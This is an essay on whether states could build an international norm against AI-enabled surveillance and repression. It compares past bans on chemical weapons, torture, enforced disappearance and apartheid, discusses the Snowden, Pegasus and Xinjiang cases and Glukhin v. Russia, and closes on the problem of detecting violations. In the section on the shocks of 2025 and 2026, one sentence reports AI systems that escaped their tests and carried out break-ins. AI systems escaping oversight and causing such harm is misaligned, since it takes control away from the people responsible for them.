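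Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 reached the United Nations partly because the victims included heads of government. The NSA had targeted the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the Brazilian president, Dilma Rousseff. Their countries proposed a resolution on privacy in the digital age, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote that December. It affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline, but the United States and its allies had first persuaded the sponsors to soften a passage on spying abroad. The Assembly has returned to the subject about every two years, and since 2015 the UN has had an independent expert on privacy. The US Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records.

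Britain, by contrast, responded to the exposure of its secret bulk data collection by making the practice legal and supervising it better. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 gave the intelligence agencies explicit authority to collect data in bulk, with judges reviewing the warrants. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights criticised Britain's earlier safeguards but accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if their safeguards are good enough.

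In July 2021 journalists and Amnesty International published an investigation of Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone and is sold to governments by the Israeli company NSO Group. They had a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had apparently selected, including those of reporters, opposition politicians and the French president. NSO denied that the numbers were a list of targets. UN experts called for a moratorium on sales, and in April 2022 Costa Rica became the first government to support one, but few others followed.

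The United States restricted American exports to NSO, and in March 2023 President Joe Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had misused. In April 2025 more than twenty governments endorsed a voluntary code, organised by Britain and France, on using such tools responsibly. The Biden administration had also suspended, for review, a contract between Immigration and Customs Enforcement and another spyware company, Paragon, but the Trump administration revived it in August 2025.

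Except in the Stasi scandal, the governments involved could name a legitimate use for what they had been doing, so reformers mostly asked for oversight by a judge or committee, or for a code, instead of a ban. These safeguards have lasted better than the limits they were meant to protect.

### Why Xinjiang produced no ban

By 2019 the outside world knew a good deal about how China used software to send people to internment camps in Xinjiang. That July, 22 governments criticised China in a letter to the president of the UN Human Rights Council. Within days, 37 others sent a letter praising China's human rights record and its campaign against terrorism. In March 2021 the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada imposed sanctions on Chinese officials, and China retaliated with sanctions.

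The strongest measure was an American law of December 2021, which requires customs officers to presume that anything made in Xinjiang involves forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Campaigners could rely on more than a century of norms against slavery. Finnemore and Sikkink note that new claims do better when they resemble an accepted rule, as when the ban on gas drew on older prohibitions of poison. No comparable norm existed against surveillance. The UNESCO recommendation against it was a month old and not binding, so a government could condemn the camps without deciding whether the surveillance software was wrong in itself.

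In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council refused even to debate Xinjiang, only the second time in its sixteen years that a motion had been defeated. Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar voted against the debate, although most of the victims were Muslims. India, Brazil and Mexico abstained.

A lack of images was part of the problem, because China kept independent investigators away from the camps. But the motion failed even though news organisations had published thousands of photographs of detainees, including teenagers and elderly women, five months earlier, in May 2022. The photographs came from hacked police computers.

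The council had acted against Myanmar in 2018, setting up a body to collect evidence of crimes against the Rohingya, another mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar is much weaker than China, which must explain a good part of the difference. But Myanmar's army had also burned villages and driven more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh, where reporters could interview them. The comparison can't show how much each factor mattered.

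Shocking events may also be more likely to lead to a ban when people fear for themselves or their families. In the 1920s people in London or Paris could imagine gas falling on their own street, and in the 1950s parents worried about fallout in their children's milk. Few people outside China expect its police to detain them. Democratic governments acted faster after the Snowden and Pegasus scandals, whose victims included their own citizens and leaders, than they did over repression in China.

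### Does a ban need bodily harm?

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink claim that campaigns do best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain between act and injury is short. There is good evidence for this. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of campaigners who made little progress against "female circumcision", since many societies value circumcision for boys. They won far more support when they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women. Norms against smoking and drinking suddenly grew stronger once people learned that second-hand smoke and alcohol harmed bystanders and unborn children. Even Price, who rejects such explanations for the ban on gas, found that pictures of the injured helped the landmine campaign.

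But bodily harm is clearly not enough to produce a ban. A firebomb injures a child as directly as gas does, and in 1945 most Americans approved of Hiroshima. Bodily harm is also not always necessary for reform. The Church Committee got a law passed largely by showing that officials had read other people's mail, but that law regulated surveillance without forbidding it, as did most reforms after the later scandals. The hypothesis therefore seems right in a weaker form. Visible injuries make it easier to ask for a complete ban, and campaigners who cannot show any usually have to settle for rules about procedure.

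Campaigners can sometimes shorten the causal chain from surveillance to injury by choosing their case well. The leaked bulletin from Xinjiang links a computer's list of suspects to more than 15,000 internments in a single week, and few documents tie surveillance more closely to injury. Campaigners could also use the other half of the hypothesis, which concerns legal equality. In December 2020 the surveillance research firm IPVM published a Huawei document about a test of face recognition software that could send the police a "Uyghur alarm". Two days later, the French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with the company. He did not need to see an injured person, because software that sorts people by ethnicity is offensive in itself. This is another reason to think that a ban on such software would be easier to win than a ban on mass surveillance.

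### The shocks of 2025 and 2026

One recent scandal led to a ban on a use of AI. Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and of children, and posted them on the social network X. The European Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025 that did not mention such images. The European Parliament and the member states added bans on them, which became law in July 2026. The victims were identifiable, the harm was immediate, making sexual images of children was already a crime almost everywhere, and no government argued that it needed the tool.

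Nothing similar has happened with repression. Hungary's threat to identify people at Budapest Pride in 2025 drew a huge crowd to the march and wide criticism abroad, but it led to no new prohibition. The killings in Iran in January 2026 were far worse than anything in the earlier surveillance scandals. But the victims were shot after street cameras had failed to deter them, and a campaigner would struggle to show that the cameras added to the deaths. Leaders did come together that year over break-ins by AI systems that had escaped their tests. Those events drew attention to governments losing control of AI, which is nearly the opposite of the worry about repression.

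If Martin Beraja is right that autocracies with AI may come to look less violent, there will be fewer images of massacres to shock people. When an AI system for repression works as intended, protests never form, and the people who would have joined may not know what stopped them. The shock would have to come from a leak, or from officials using the system against people who thought they were safe, as happened to the bank customers in Henan. A system that needs fewer clerks and informers has fewer insiders who might leak, though one insider can now copy in an hour as much material as the Stasi kept on miles of shelves.

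The declaration of 1899 suggests that campaigners needn't wait for a shocking event. Governments could agree to forbid a practice that hardly any of them has yet adopted, such as transcribing every conversation in the street. Some might sign for the same reason the delegates did at The Hague, because they would give up nothing by doing so. The promise might well fail the first time a government had a strong reason to break it, but other governments would have a rule to cite when the recordings leaked.

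## Earlier bans on methods of domestic repression and why governments complied

States have banned torture, enforced disappearance and apartheid, and these bans are the closest precedents for a norm against AI-enabled repression. Where governments obeyed them, fear of retaliation in kind was at most a minor reason. An army that considered using gas in 1940 had to expect gas in return, but a government that tortures its own prisoners doesn't face a similar risk, because the prisoners can't retaliate and no other state would torture anyone in reply.

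### How reciprocity works in war

Reciprocity means that a party keeps a rule because it expects others to answer a violation in kind. Morrow's *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) measured how far reciprocity explains whether armies obey the laws of war by scoring how well each state kept the rules towards each of its opponents. According to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, the data covers the wars between states from 1899 to 1991 and nine subjects, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians.

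Once one side had broken a rule, the other usually broke it too. The chance of this was over 40 per cent on the next day and 95 per cent within a month, although Morrow can't show that every such response was retaliation. Treaties helped mainly when both sides had ratified them. States then complied fully or to a high degree in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent of other cases. The gap is small, but Morrow's fuller statistical models also support it. Compliance was worst where only one side had ratified.

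Reciprocity does little to protect people who can't retaliate. Morrow identified 17 cases in which a state began serious violations early in a war even though his model predicted that it would probably commit none. In at least 11 of them, the state stood to gain even if its victim retaliated. Japan used gas on Chinese troops who had none, and Italy bombed civilians in Ethiopia, which had too few aircraft to respond. A government's own citizens are even less able to retaliate than these victims were.

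Other states could punish repression by different means, such as restricting trade. Morrow found little sign that armies at war regularly answered the violation of one rule by breaking a different one. But he considers the evidence weak, and a trade embargo is a much smaller step than shooting prisoners. Even so, a foreign government has to choose such a penalty, defend it to its own exporters and perhaps maintain it for years.

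The lack of reciprocity makes Amodei's proposal that democracies limit themselves first much less risky than disarming first. An army that obeys a rule while its enemy breaks it may lose the war, but Norway would not become weaker relative to China by forbidding its own police to identify protesters. The proposal might have a commercial cost, since Chinese software firms became more productive after winning police contracts.

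### Enforced disappearance

Governments made prisoners vanish long before the 1970s. Germany's "Night and Fog" decree of 1941 ordered that resistance suspects from occupied countries disappear without word to their families. But Dulitzky writes that neither national nor international institutions treated disappearance as a distinct problem until it became a method of government in Latin America, where the word *desaparecido* for its victims originated.

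The soldiers who seized power in Argentina in March 1976 sent squads to abduct people from their homes. The regime held these people in secret prisons, killed most of them and told their relatives that the state knew nothing. Without a prisoner, a trial or a body, critics had little evidence on which to base a protest. An official commission later documented 8,961 disappearances, and human rights groups put the total as high as 30,000.

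On 30 April 1977, fourteen women met in the Plaza de Mayo, in front of the presidential palace in Buenos Aires, to ask where their children were. The police told them they couldn't stand in a group, so they walked around the square in pairs, and they came back every week. A naval officer, Alfredo Astiz, joined them by pretending his brother had disappeared. That December the navy abducted twelve people connected with the group, including three of its founders, but the others kept marching.

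The families also looked for help abroad. The United States had blocked credit for turbines that Argentina wanted for a dam, but relented in 1978 after the junta agreed to admit the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The commission visited in September 1979 and received more than 5,000 complaints from relatives. Disappearances had already fallen sharply by then. Foreign pressure probably contributed to the decline, but the junta had also killed most of the people it was looking for.

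In December 1978 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on disappeared persons. The resolution began as a Colombian draft with 24 co-sponsors, according to the United Nations' *International Convention for Protection from Enforced Disappearance* (2014). In 1980 the UN set up a working group that sent the names of missing people to their governments and asked for an explanation.

In 1988 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights dealt with the problem of proof in its first judgment on a disappearance, that of Manfredo Velásquez, a Honduran student who had vanished in 1981. Honduras had no record of detaining him, so the judges accepted indirect evidence. They found that officials had been carrying out or tolerating such kidnappings at the time and that this one fitted the pattern. They also held that a state must investigate a disappearance whoever is responsible, so a government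 could no longer avoid responsibility just by keeping no records.

The worldwide treaty took another 18 years. A federation of Latin American families had drafted one in the early 1980s, but the UN adopted only a declaration in 1992, and the Americas agreed on a regional treaty in 1994. The General Assembly adopted the *International Convention for the Protection of All Persons from Enforced Disappearance* on 20 December 2006, and it came into force four years later, after twenty states had ratified it (United Nations). *NGO Contributions to Eradicate Enforced Disappearances in Latin America* (Baranowska and Kolaković-Bojović, 2025) describes the part that NGOs played throughout, and UN Geneva (2026) gives particular credit to families on several continents. Their influence shows in the convention's text, which treats anyone directly harmed by a disappearance as a victim with a right to know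 the truth.

By 2025 fewer than half of the UN's members had joined the convention against enforced disappearance. Mexico was among the first, yet its official register lists more than 120,000 missing people, many of them victims of criminal gangs that sometimes work with the police. The ban has made governments less willing to defend disappearances, but it has had less effect on whether they happen in countries like Mexico.

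Families were effective campaigners because they knew at once that someone was missing, and because even dictators found it awkward to call a mother a subversive for asking about her son. Surveillance rarely gives anyone such a clear grievance.

### Torture

The campaign against torture grew partly out of events in Greece, where army officers seized power in April 1967. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against Greece under the European Convention on Human Rights, although the victims were Greeks. Lawyers working for Amnesty International, then a small organisation that wrote letters on behalf of prisoners, helped collect testimony. The European Commission of Human Rights concluded that the Greek police practised torture. In December 1969 Greece left the Council of Europe before the other members could vote to suspend it.

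Amnesty International launched its first worldwide campaign to abolish torture in 1972 (Amnesty International, 2021), in December according to EBSCO's *Amnesty International Works to Prevent Torture*. It collected more than a million signatures and published a 225-page survey of the methods governments were using. UNESCO withdrew its offer of a hall in Paris for a conference on torture when officials saw that the survey named many of its member states. General Augusto Pinochet's coup in Chile came in September 1973, nine months after the launch, so it can't have prompted the campaign, although Amnesty International's *‘No safe haven for torturers’* (2014) describes the campaign as partly a response to it. The mass arrests in Santiago's stadium did make torture much harder for the UN to avoid.

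The General Assembly condemned torture that November and adopted a declaration against it in 1975. Sweden submitted a draft treaty in 1978, and the Assembly adopted the Convention against Torture on 10 December 1984. Under the convention, neither war nor any other emergency can justify torture. A state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must either extradite him or consider prosecuting him, wherever the crime took place. Governments argued for years over this rule and over a committee that could investigate systematic torture. They settled the dispute over the committee by letting states opt out of its inquiries.

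Pinochet's government ratified the convention in September 1988, days before a plebiscite on whether he should stay in power. He lost the vote and left office in 1990. In October 1998 British police arrested him in a London clinic at the request of a Spanish judge. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he could face extradition for torture committed after December 1988, by which time the convention bound Chile, Spain and Britain. A ratification that had seemed to carry no risk for him led to 16 months of house arrest, which ended when the British government sent him home as unfit for trial.

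Torture was already a crime in most countries, so Amnesty could ask governments to obey their own laws, and officials who tortured had to lie about it. A campaign against police surveillance would lack this advantage because such surveillance is usually legal. Even with existing laws against torture, the results of the ban are disappointing. Amnesty's secretary general looked back on the convention against torture in *Thirty Years of Broken Promises* (Shetty, 2014). That year, Amnesty said it had reported torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over the previous five years. The United States was among the governments that had tortured prisoners since 2001.

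### Apartheid

In 1946, India complained to the UN about South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin, two years before South Africa adopted apartheid as official policy. South Africa replied that this was a domestic matter, an argument China also uses today. Most Western governments accepted it until March 1960, when police at Sharpeville shot dead 69 people protesting against the pass laws. Sixteen African countries joined the UN that year, and in 1962 the General Assembly asked members to break off diplomatic relations and trade with South Africa. In 1973 it adopted a convention that declared apartheid a crime against humanity.

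South Africa's main trading partners ignored the request and stayed out of the convention. In 1974 the United States, Britain and France vetoed South Africa's expulsion from the UN. They agreed to a compulsory arms embargo only in November 1977, after police killed hundreds of people during the Soweto uprising and the activist Steve Biko died in custody.

Economic pressure became serious in the mid-1980s, after a revolt had begun in South Africa's Black townships. In July 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans, partly because shareholders and customers objected to the loans and partly because the country had become a bad risk. Other banks followed, the currency collapsed and the government suspended repayments. In October 1986 the US Congress overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto to impose trade sanctions. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised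 the African National Congress (ANC) and released Nelson Mandela, and in April 1994 South Africans of all races voted together for the first time.

Scholars disagree about how much the sanctions contributed to ending apartheid. The economist Philip Levy (1999), in *Sanctions on South Africa*, argued that they did little economic damage. He gave more weight to Black resistance, the inefficiency of an economy that kept most of its workers out of skilled jobs, and the fall of the Soviet bloc, which made an ANC government less frightening to white voters. Audie Klotz (1995), in *Norms in International Relations*, focused on why governments imposed sanctions at all. American governments had seen South Africa as a useful anti-communist ally and a source of minerals. She argued that they changed course because activists persuaded Congress that a country committed to racial equality at home could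 not support apartheid abroad. Both may be right, since a norm can explain why states imposed sanctions even if the sanctions were not decisive.

White South Africans also wanted to be accepted as part of the West. The sports boycott hurt many people who never noticed a trade embargo. In a referendum in March 1992, 69 per cent of white voters voted to continue negotiations, after campaigners warned that refusing would bring renewed isolation.

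The pass laws are the part of apartheid that most resembles AI-enabled repression. Officials arrested or prosecuted people under them more than 17 million times between 1916 and 1984, but so many Black workers moved to the cities anyway that the government repealed the main controls in 1986. To enforce the laws, police had to stop people and ask for their documents. Facial recognition cameras could have checked everyone leaving a railway station, and the government might have kept the system for longer.

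South Africa was also much easier to pressure than China. It depended on foreign loans and had no veto in the UN Security Council. Most of its people were Black, and its mines and factories couldn't run without their labour, whereas Uyghurs make up about 1 per cent of China's population.

### Pressure from inside and outside

*The Power of Human Rights*, by Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink (1999), combines these influences in a "spiral model", which they and other scholars developed from the experience of eleven countries, including Chile and South Africa. At first, a government represses its people and keeps the outside world from noticing. Local activists then get information out to foreign organisations, which persuade their own governments to complain. The regime responds by denying that its treatment of its people is anyone else's business.

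If the pressure continues, the regime makes concessions it considers minor, such as releasing some prisoners or inviting a commission, as Argentina did in 1978. These concessions give local activists more room to organise, and officials begin to argue about particular cases instead of rejecting the rules outright. Eventually the government, or more often its successor, ratifies treaties and changes its laws. In the last phase, it obeys them out of habit. A country can get stuck at any point or return to repression.

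Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, points out that rulers in the model's early phases don't change their minds but calculate how to respond to protest at home and criticism from abroad. Some come to believe in the rules only later, and he objects that the model does not explain why persuasion should have to wait until activists have weakened them. His own research on how European countries adopted new standards for citizenship and minority rights suggests that persuasion can work earlier. Political pressure and calculation explained more in Germany, which had established parties and interest groups, while persuasion mattered more in newly independent Ukraine, where many officials were new to politics and still forming their views. A new government might therefore agree to limit police surveillance before its security services depend on it.

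In *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), Risse, Ropp and Sikkink accepted that the spiral works only if a regime is vulnerable to pressure, because it needs foreign money or cares about its reputation. The regime must also control its police well enough to change what they do. A powerful autocracy such as China is much less vulnerable than Argentina or South Africa was.

In democracies, courts and elections can restrain repression without much foreign help. In September 1999, after years of petitions from detainees and a local human rights group, Israel's Supreme Court forbade interrogators to shake prisoners violently or tie them in painful positions, although the country had recently suffered a series of suicide bombings. The ban was incomplete because interrogators could still plead necessity if prosecuted. Elections are a less certain protection. They remove governments that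 abuse the majority, but voters may not care what the police do to a minority, or may approve of it.

### Whether human rights treaties change behaviour

These cases can't show whether treaties usually help, because scholars chose many of them for their success. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) used data on 166 countries over several decades to compare those that had ratified treaties with those that hadn't. It covered five areas, including torture, genocide and fair trials, and allowed for differences such as wealth, war and democracy. Countries that had ratified often had no better records than similar countries that hadn't, and some had worse ones. Hathaway argued that governments win praise as soon as they ratify, but hardly anyone checks what they do afterwards, so a government can ratify to reduce the pressure for real change.

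Her comparison is hard to interpret because governments that ratify a treaty may differ from others in ways that also affect how they behave. Daniel Hill (2010), in *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior*, tried to correct for this by matching each country that ratified with one that had been similar beforehand but had not ratified. Ratifying the torture convention was still associated with worse practices, as was ratifying the main treaty on civil and political rights. Ratifying the convention on discrimination against women was associated with better ones. However, matching can only account for measured differences, and nobody has a good measure of what a dictator intends when he signs a treaty.

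Beth Simmons (2009) argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that averaging across all countries hides the effect of human rights treaties. A treaty gives citizens a legal argument and a reason to expect more from their government, but they will use it only if they have something to gain and some chance of succeeding. People in stable democracies already have most of these rights, and people in harsh dictatorships can't safely demand them. She therefore expected the largest effect in countries that were partly democratic or in transition, and her statistical analysis of torture supported this. To separate a treaty's effect from a government's prior intentions, she used factors that influence ratification but should not directly influence torture, such as how hard it is to approve treaties under a country's constitution.

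*Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (Christopher Fariss, 2014) questioned the measurements used in most of these studies, which rely on scores that researchers assign after reading annual reports by Amnesty and the US State Department. Those organisations have better information than they did in 1980, and they criticise abuses that they used to overlook, such as beatings in ordinary police stations. A country with the same score in 1980 and 2010 may therefore have improved. Fariss combined 13 sources in a statistical model that allowed the standard behind the annual reports to change over time. With this adjustment, he found that governments' treatment of their people had improved since the early 1980s and that countries that had ratified the torture convention compared well with those that had not.

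David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018) replied in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* that most of this improvement came from a few sources on mass killing, which the model assumes kept a constant standard. Mass killing has become rarer, but that doesn't prove that torture has. Researchers still disagree about this. Simmons's claim seems the safest to rely on, because it fits the cases and explains why the average effect is so hard to find.

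Measuring the effect of a treaty on AI-enabled repression would be even harder. Existing scores count killings, torture, disappearances and political prisoners. If a government used AI to deter opposition, and so killed, tortured or jailed fewer people, its score would improve, and a researcher might wrongly credit a treaty the government had recently signed.

### When citizens cannot organise

Almost everything that has replaced retaliation as a reason to comply depends on people who can meet, collect evidence and find lawyers, and AI-enabled repression undermines their ability to do so. Astiz needed months among the mothers of the Plaza de Mayo to learn who mattered. Today the police could match fourteen faces in a square to the national identity register the same afternoon, and use phone records to see whom the women had visited that week.

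The earlier campaigns took a lot of patient work, as in Chile. The Vicariate of Solidarity, a Catholic organisation in Santiago, filed thousands of petitions asking judges to order the release of detainees. The courts rejected nearly all of them, but the files later became evidence for truth commissions and prosecutions. In the 1988 plebiscite, opposition volunteers counted the votes themselves, which made it harder for Pinochet to falsify the result. The secret police knew about much of this but couldn't watch everyone involved.

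A government that can let a foreign commission visit and then find out who spoke to its members now has less reason to make even minor concessions. The progression from denial to concessions in the spiral model of human rights change would then stop at denial.

The countries where Simmons found treaties most helpful are similar to the weak democracies that, in Beraja's data, became less democratic after importing surveillance AI. If the technology contributed to that decline, a campaign should prioritize these countries, because their citizens can still use a treaty but may soon lose that ability.

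Governments that use surveillance still face some pressure. Exiles can testify, foreign courts can try officials who travel, and banks can refuse loans. Iranians rose up in January 2026 despite the cameras. But exiles depend on information from people still in the country, and foreign pressure on South Africa became serious only once the townships were in revolt.

### *Glukhin v. Russia*

An international court has already ruled on facial recognition used against a protester, so we can see how the substitutes for retaliation performed. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin took a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison, on the Moscow metro. The figure held a banner protesting against the charge. The police found pictures of Glukhin on Telegram and had his name and address within two days. On 30 August they arrested him at a metro station,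 and he said the officers told him that the cameras had recognised him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice of a demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

Russian courts rejected Glukhin's appeal, and in March 2020 a Moscow court dismissed a more general challenge to the cameras. The Moscow Times (2020) quoted the activist's lawyer as saying that the ruling left "no legal defenses for facial recognition complaints". RFE/RL reported that in February 2020 police detained activists who had painted their faces to confuse the cameras and gathered outside the presidential administration.

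Glukhin had meanwhile complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled unanimously for him on 4 July 2023. The court first had to establish that the police had used facial recognition, which was difficult because Russian law did not require them to record it. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the judges inferred it from the speed of the identification, the government's failure to deny it and reports of many similar cases. The Inter-American court had made a similar inference in 1988, when Honduras had no record of detaining Velásquez. Courts can apparently adapt to repression that leaves no official trace, provided that somebody has documented the pattern. In Glukhin's case, much of the documentation came from OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests.

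The judges held that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to freedom of expression and private life. He had harmed nobody, and Russian law did not limit the kinds of offence for which the police could use the technology. The judges called its use against a peaceful protester incompatible with the values of a democratic society and awarded Glukhin €9,800, plus costs.

The judges also said explicitly that they were not deciding whether facial recognition could be justified in general. Cocito (2024) observes in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the court considered the technology highly intrusive but did not find it inconsistent with fundamental rights. The judgment reproduces a firmer rule, recommended by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights in June 2020, that states should never use facial recognition to identify people who take part peacefully in an assembly. The judges came close to that rule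 on the facts of the case but did not adopt it for every case.

Russia had stopped cooperating with the court by the time of the judgment. The Council of Europe had expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and the European Convention ceased to bind it that September. Russia was still obliged to carry out judgments about earlier events, but the Council of Europe's *Table of cases and groups of cases concerning the Russian Federation* (2025) shows that by March 2025 it had sent no information about Glukhin's case. In a letter that December, the Council of Europe (2025) told Russia's foreign minister that there was no sign Moscow had acted on any of the court's judgments since 2022, and that unpaid compensation exceeded €3.1 billion. The court has continued to rule on Russian cases, delivering 156 judgments in 2025, of which 153 found a violation (European Court of Human Rights,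 2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *Pending Russia cases 44% of ECtHR files* reports that Russian cases now make up nearly 44 per cent of those with judgments still to be carried out.

The police have kept using the cameras, and Moscow had more than 220,000 of them by 2022. A month after the judgment, OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) listed at least 595 known uses of facial recognition against dissenters, including preventive arrests around public holidays. OVD-Info had helped detainees bring 18 lawsuits by the end of 2022, and the lower courts had rejected every challenge that it knew of. Kyrgyzstan, where many Russians had gone to escape the draft, had joined the Russian system.

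In October 2025 a rights group said that the metro's cameras were also helping police detain young men who had gone to court to contest their conscription. According to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025), recruitment offices marked these men in government databases as if they were draft dodgers, which made them easier to arrest.

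Officials present Moscow's facial recognition system as a success against ordinary crime. In August 2026 the city's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said it had identified more than 30,000 criminals, according to *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц* on the state broadcaster's site Vesti.ru. President Vladimir Putin also credited it with reducing crime, according to Москва 24's *Путин отметил, что система распознавания лиц в Москве помогла снизить преступность* (2026).

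People in Moscow still protest when they get the chance. On 4 October 2026 young opponents of the war joined a rally that the authorities had allowed the Communist Party to hold, and shouted their own slogans. The organisers counted 65 detentions. In Meduza's *Young anti-war protesters turn a sanctioned Communist Party rally in Moscow* (2026), a law student who was there described an infiltrator who walked up to marchers and pointed them out to the police, much as Astiz had done in 1977. She didn't mention cameras. The police evidently still find human informers useful, and the cameras had not deterred everyone.

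In this case, the effect of AI can't be separated from that of an increasingly harsh dictatorship. Russia left the Strasbourg system because of a war, and its courts were failing protesters before the metro had facial recognition. The case does show that an international court's ruling has little force when the government no longer wants to belong to the court's system and its own judges won't apply the ruling. The convention still binds the 46 remaining members of the Council of Europe, where protesters' lawyers can cite *Glukhin* as a precedent. But the ruling did not stop Hungary from passing its law on Pride marches two years later.

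Greece was outside the Council of Europe for only five years. The junta collapsed in July 1974 after its intervention in Cyprus failed, the new government rejoined the Council that November, and in 1975 Greek courts convicted military policemen of torture. A future Russian government that wanted to return would face Glukhin's case and hundreds of others. But the Greek junta had ignored the ruling on torture for more than four years, and it fell because of a military failure.

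## Detecting violations

Other governments can penalise repression only if they know about it and can prove it. In Glukhin's case, even the judges had to infer that Moscow's police had used facial recognition. Some older prohibitions gave outsiders much better ways to detect violations, and one gave them almost none.

### What four monitoring systems can observe

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest system for detecting violations. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the sites where they made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then watch them destroy both. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. They also visit commercial chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. A member that suspects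 another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice, though no member has done so.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, within weeks of the gas attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed. Inspectors soon suspected that the declaration was incomplete, and chemical attacks continued. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW found impurities in the sarin that matched chemicals from Syria's stockpile, and that October it held the government responsible. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018 the OPCW's members authorized its staff to name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, and the staff have since blamed the Syrian air force for several.

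The punishment was weak. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base in 2017, and a year later it bombed three sites with Britain and France. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Two months later Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such effort since 2014. Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, a report for the Syrian state news agency, described the weapons as stocks that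 the old regime had never declared. The inspectors had been right to doubt Assad's declaration, but they could do little about it until the government changed.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest germ-warfare programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years nobody abroad could disprove it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Much of what Western governments knew about the wider programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

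Governments spent six years negotiating inspections for biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. A vat that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and American officials argued that inspectors would expose trade secrets without catching cheats.

A protocol to the UN torture convention, in force since 2006, allows a UN committee of 25 experts to enter any place of detention in a state that has joined, read the registers and talk to prisoners in private. Each of these states must also set up a national body that makes such visits regularly. The UN committee normally keeps its findings confidential unless the government agrees to publish them, and if officials obstruct it, it can do little except leave. It suspended a visit to Australia in October 2022 after New South Wales refused to let it into the state's prisons, and later cancelled the visit. China, Russia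 and the United States have not joined the protocol.

The landmine treaty relies mainly on its members' reports about themselves. It also provides for fact-finding missions, but members have never sent one. Campaigners do much of the checking. Since 1999, researchers around the world have compiled the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor* from official declarations, news reports, casualty records and the findings of clearance teams. Governments can refuse these researchers entry but can't veto what they publish. Mines also make unusually good evidence, since they stay where soldiers put them and their markings often identify the manufacturer. After campaigners and journalists reported new minefields near Sanaa, Yemen's government admitted in November 2013 that its forces had violated the treaty two years earlier.

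### Seeing a system and proving what it is for

An inspector who finds sarin in a soil sample needs to establish who released it, but not whether releasing it was acceptable. AI-enabled repression is more like a vat that can make either vaccines or biological weapons, because the tool also has accepted uses. The government's use of it is often lawful, so officials needn't hide it. Moscow's mayor, for example, boasts about his city's cameras. The tool is mostly software that runs inside the state's own buildings, and a ministry can alter or delete it in minutes. Inspectors who entered the control room would find screens, servers and a list of wanted faces, but they would still have to discover who was on the list and why.

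Darius Rejali, a political scientist who studies torture, described a similar problem in *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy* (Harper's, 2008). An inspector who found straps and a bucket of water in an interrogation room would investigate. But police have authorised uses for stun guns, which leave few marks, so an inspector can hardly tell when an officer has used one for torture. Facial recognition also has authorised uses, so an inspector would also struggle to tell when police have used it for repression.

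Detecting a system is therefore much easier than proving that it serves repression. Sania and colleagues compared six surveillance systems using public sources, and could usually establish who had bought a system, what officials said it was for and where it operated. They found little about the data and models behind any of the systems except the Amsterdam welfare program. They also found less about safeguards and oversight, which an outsider would most need to know about, for the Russian, Chinese and Israeli systems than for the others.

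Suppose a government gains 10 units from a surveillance system and would lose 50 if other states found out it was using the system for repression. If the probability of being found out is *p*, the expected loss is 50*p*. The threat deters the government only if 50*p* is greater than 10, so *p* must be above 0.2.

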